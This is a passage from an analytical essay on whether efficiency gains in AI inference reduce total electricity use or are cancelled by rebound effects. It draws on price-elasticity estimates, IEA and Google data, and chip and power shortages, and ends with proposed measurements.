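All these calculations hold the number and type of queries fixed. When efficiency makes a service cheaper, people may use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect and measure it as the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving)

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound, or the share of the expected saving that was lost, was 30% at first and 50% later. If the rebound exceeds 100%, efficiency raises total energy use. This is known as Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

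Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, apply the idea to AI. They separate direct rebound, where people use more of a service because it is cheaper, from indirect rebound, where the saving leads to more consumption of something else. For example, new AI features may persuade people to replace a working phone. Cheap computing can also create new industries, which they call an economy-wide effect. As evidence of direct rebound, they point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million data-centre GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation of chips is more efficient than the last.

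Growth since then fits their argument. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet in 2025, electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres and by 50% in those built for AI. Google shows the same pattern. In *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, Gomes (2025) announced the 33-fold reduction alongside a 27% rise in data-centre electricity use in 2024. Google's electricity demand then rose by 37% in 2025, its largest increase ever, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

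These figures show that efficiency has not been enough to stop growth, but they don't show that efficiency caused it. Better models would have attracted more users even if the energy per query had stayed the same. Google's totals also include search, video and cloud customers.

But demand would probably have been lower without the efficiency gains. If AI data centres use 1.5 times as much electricity as a year earlier and each task needs a tenth of the energy, they could handle 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. Few people would have paid for that many tasks if each had still needed as much energy as before, and there would not have been enough electricity to run them.

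### How buyers respond to lower prices

Price data give a more direct test. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a query falls in proportion to its energy, then:

new total / old total = (1 − saving per query)^(1 − elasticity)

If a method saves 40% of the energy per query and the elasticity is 0.5, total electricity use falls by 23%, so the rebound cancels a little under half of the saving. With an elasticity of 1, the total doesn't change, and with an elasticity of 1.2, it rises by 11%.

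The available estimates fall on both sides of 1:

| Market | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Different AI models on OpenRouter | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Different providers of the same open AI model | 1.1 |
| Early Amazon cloud computing, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Later studies of rented cloud computers | About 0.5 to 0.9 |

The lowest estimate of elasticity comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. It compares models with different prices, but better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. This hides much of the effect of price, so the true elasticity is probably higher.

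*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by comparing companies that sell the same open model at different prices. Its estimate of 1.1 is too high for the market as a whole, because a customer who switches to a cheaper provider adds nothing to total use. Some of the switching is automatic, since OpenRouter's software can choose a cheaper provider for the customer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Jevons' paradox is unlikely in the short run.

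They don't settle what happens in the long run, because companies need time to find uses for cheaper models. Of the cloud estimates that *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) brings together, the only one clearly above 1 comes from the early years of cloud computing, when customers were still finding uses for it. AI may be at a similar stage.

The formula also assumes that electricity use and price fall together, but whether they do depends on the method. Ostrovsky notes that energy costs little compared with the chips. Lowering an idle chip's clock speed saves electricity but hardly changes the cost of an answer, so it should cause little rebound. Ending a chain of reasoning early also frees the chip for other work, which lowers the cost of an answer much more. The adaptive methods that work best on a busy server are therefore also the most likely to increase demand.

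### Did efficiency hold back growth in the past?

Data centres' electricity use has grown more slowly than many people feared. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of all US electricity by 2010, but data centres' actual share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centres' use in 2030 at 8,000 terawatt-hours a year, while the IEA now expects 950. Oviedo and colleagues argue that forecasters in both cases extrapolated the growth in demand and overlooked rapid gains in efficiency.

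Luccioni and colleagues accept much of this. They write that efficiency was largely enough to limit the environmental impact of computing in the past, but doubt it will be enough for generative AI. They also acknowledge that Jevons' paradox simplifies the links between efficiency, growth and behaviour.

A failed forecast is weak evidence about rebound, because forecasters can be wrong about demand as well as efficiency. The past record does show that rebound needn't exceed 100%, since the efficiency gains of those years restrained electricity use rather than increasing it. But earlier computing tasks, such as serving a web page, needed a roughly fixed amount of work, whereas a reasoning model can use almost any amount of computing to look for a better answer. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that this removes the natural limit on demand that made earlier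 efficiency gains effective.

### Spending the savings on harder queries

Adaptive computation makes this kind of rebound especially easy. A system that saves tokens on simple questions can use them on difficult ones, and several of the methods were designed to do that. Nguyen's method, for example, kept the total number of attempts fixed and used the better allocation to raise accuracy. The router in ChatGPT increased the use of reasoning among free users. Both systems allocated computation more carefully, but electricity use did not fall.

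Similarly, buyers seem to respond to lower prices by moving to more capable models. Demirer and colleagues found that models of a given ability had become up to a thousand times cheaper in about two years, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025.

They are also giving models longer tasks. OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 5 trillion tokens a week in spring 2025 to over 31 trillion in late May 2026, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). By then, agents were generating more traffic than people and using about 15 times as many tokens per request. Electricity use will have risen by less than the token count, because part of the increase came from OpenRouter's growth as a business and many of an agent's tokens are cache reads, which use little energy.

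Simple queries add little to AI's total energy use. The IEA calculates that replacing every internet search with a short AI query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. Reasoning, agents and video can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) infers from the scale of investment that these uses will have to grow very quickly, because efficiency is improving too fast for existing uses to fill the planned data centres.

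### When chips or power are scarce

Supply shortages, rather than demand, may determine the total over the next few years. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and long waits for grid connections. The agency expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Despite much higher investment, it has kept its forecast for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025 because these shortages limit how quickly companies can build.

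If customers want more computing than the available chips can supply, a method that frees chip time lets the operator answer more queries with the same chips. The chips stay busy, and total electricity use hardly changes. If electricity is the scarce resource, the operator can use the power saved to run more chips, and total electricity use stays near the supply limit. In both cases, extra use cancels nearly all the savings (a rebound close to 100%), whatever the price elasticity. People still benefit, because they get more or better answers.

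Ostrovsky expects power supply to follow demand in the longer run, because companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the electricity. Efficiency would then affect how many data centres companies build. They might build fewer because each can do more work, or more because each earns more money. Oviedo and colleagues' reasoning supports the second possibility, since they call the cost per token the dominant driver of AI adoption and acknowledge that lower energy per query can increase total use.

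Luccioni and colleagues note that policies that make energy and other resources more expensive have limited some rebound effects in the past. Governments could tax data-centre electricity, for example, which would offset part of the price cut that an efficiency gain allows.

### What evidence could settle the question

A provider could measure the direct rebound with an experiment. It could introduce shorter reasoning for a random half of its users, pass the saving on to them as lower prices or higher usage limits, and compare the two groups' total electricity use over several months. Comparing energy per query wouldn't be enough, because users might send more queries or choose harder tasks. The experiment would still miss the effect of new products and data centres, which take years to appear.

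To separate those longer-term effects, researchers would need companies to publish three quantities for each kind of task over time:

total energy = number of requests × tokens per request × energy per token

If energy per token fell and the other two quantities grew no faster than before, efficiency would have lowered the total. If use grew faster after a price cut, but only for the tasks that became cheaper, that would be good evidence of rebound. Google currently publishes a median for one product and a total for the whole company, but no figures in between.

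Data on idle chips would show whether the supply of chips or demand limits total electricity use. If demand is the limit, a more efficient method should leave more chips idle, and operators could switch some off or cancel orders. If supply is the limit, the chips should stay equally busy while the number of tokens rises. If electricity use jumps once the memory shortage ends and chips become plentiful, that would suggest that scarcity, rather than efficiency, had been holding it down.
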